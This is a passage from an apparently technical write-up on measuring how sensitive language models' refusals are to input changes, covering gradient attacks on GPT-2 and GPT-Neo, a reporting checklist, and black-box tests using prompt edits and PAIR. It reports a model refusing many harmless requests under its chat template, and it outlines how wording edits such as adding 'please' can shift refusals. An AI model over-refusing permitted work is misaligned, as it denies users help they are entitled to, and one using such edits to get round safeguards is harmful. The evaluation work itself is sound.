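The experiments estimate the divergence by gradient search, which can underestimate the worst case. Nguyen and Zhu compared GPT-2 and GPT-Neo 125M on sentences that end in "because it is", and allowed only adjectives as the next word. One attack changed GPT-2's prediction for a sentence about a laboratory from "open" to "closed". Several attacks on GPT-2 caused large changes while staying within or close to the monitor's limit, but many of the strongest attacks on GPT-Neo exceeded it.

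The comparison shows a difference in sensitivity, but no prompt was harmful and neither model had been trained to refuse. A model that ignored its input would get the best possible score. To measure safety, researchers would need to combine the divergence with a test of whether the original and altered responses are harmful.

### What a report has to state

A sensitivity figure is useful only if other researchers can tell what it measures and compare it with the distance to a change in the model's behaviour.

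| Information | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Output: largest logit, log odds or probability of refusal | The same prompt can look flat for one output and steep for another |
| Layer, norm and unit of the input change | Doubling the length of all embeddings halves the gradient |
| Radius, or a statement that the figure is a gradient at one point | A point value can miss a steep region nearby |
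| Lower estimate or upper bound, with the number of samples, steps and restarts | Gradient masking can hide steep regions, and only an upper bound supports a certificate |
| Margin at the same prompts | The ratio of margin to constant does not change when the logits are rescaled |
| Harmful and harmless prompts, their lengths, and how often the model refuses each group | Constant compliance and constant refusal both look insensitive |
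| Spread of the results, including the highest values | An average can hide a few fragile prompts |
| Comparison model and its training | Other training can change sensitivity too |
| Chat template, the fixed text that marks the user's and the model's turns | A model can refuse far more often with the template than without it |

The last row reflects a problem that Xhonneux and colleagues found in earlier evaluations, which tested safety with the chat template and usefulness without it. The R2D2 version of Zephyr did well on standard knowledge tests without the template, but refused many simple, harmless requests with it.

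Suppose a report gives a median gradient norm of 8 per average embedding length for the log odds of refusal. The reader can't tell from this figure alone whether the sensitivity is high. If the log odds are 6 at a typical prompt, a linear estimate, which is not a guarantee, puts the point of even odds 6/8 = 0.75 average embedding lengths away, or about half the distance between "design" and "history" in the earlier example.

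### Measuring without the weights

An evaluator who can only send prompts can still measure how often edits to the text change the model's behaviour. The evaluator first runs the unchanged prompt many times to find out how often the model refuses it.

In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) took 200 examples from each task and made 200 versions of each, with different formatting or with typing errors and similar changes that keep the meaning. They compared logits, but an evaluator could edit harmful requests in the same way and count refusals. If the model refuses all 200 versions of a harmful request, the failure rate for edits of that kind is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. This limit applies to randomly chosen edits, not to an attacker who searches for the worst one. Attacks such as PAIR, which need only the model's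 replies, can test that case.

Zhou and colleagues also recommend separating the average shift in the output from the variation around it, because subtracting a constant can sometimes correct the average shift. They argue that a small Lipschitz constant does not ensure robustness when the average shift is large, but a small constant limits every individual shift and therefore the average. Their warning still matters in practice because nobody has shown that large language models have small constants.

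The argument about D/d also applies to text. Suppose a model refuses a harmful prompt 98% of the time and a harmless one 2% of the time, and four single-word edits turn the first prompt into the second. At least one of those edits must change the refusal rate by 24 points or more. An evaluator can find such an edit by running every prompt along the way about 100 times. If the rate drops when "history" replaces "design", the model is responding to the content of the request, but if it drops when the evaluator adds "please", the refusal depends on the wording.
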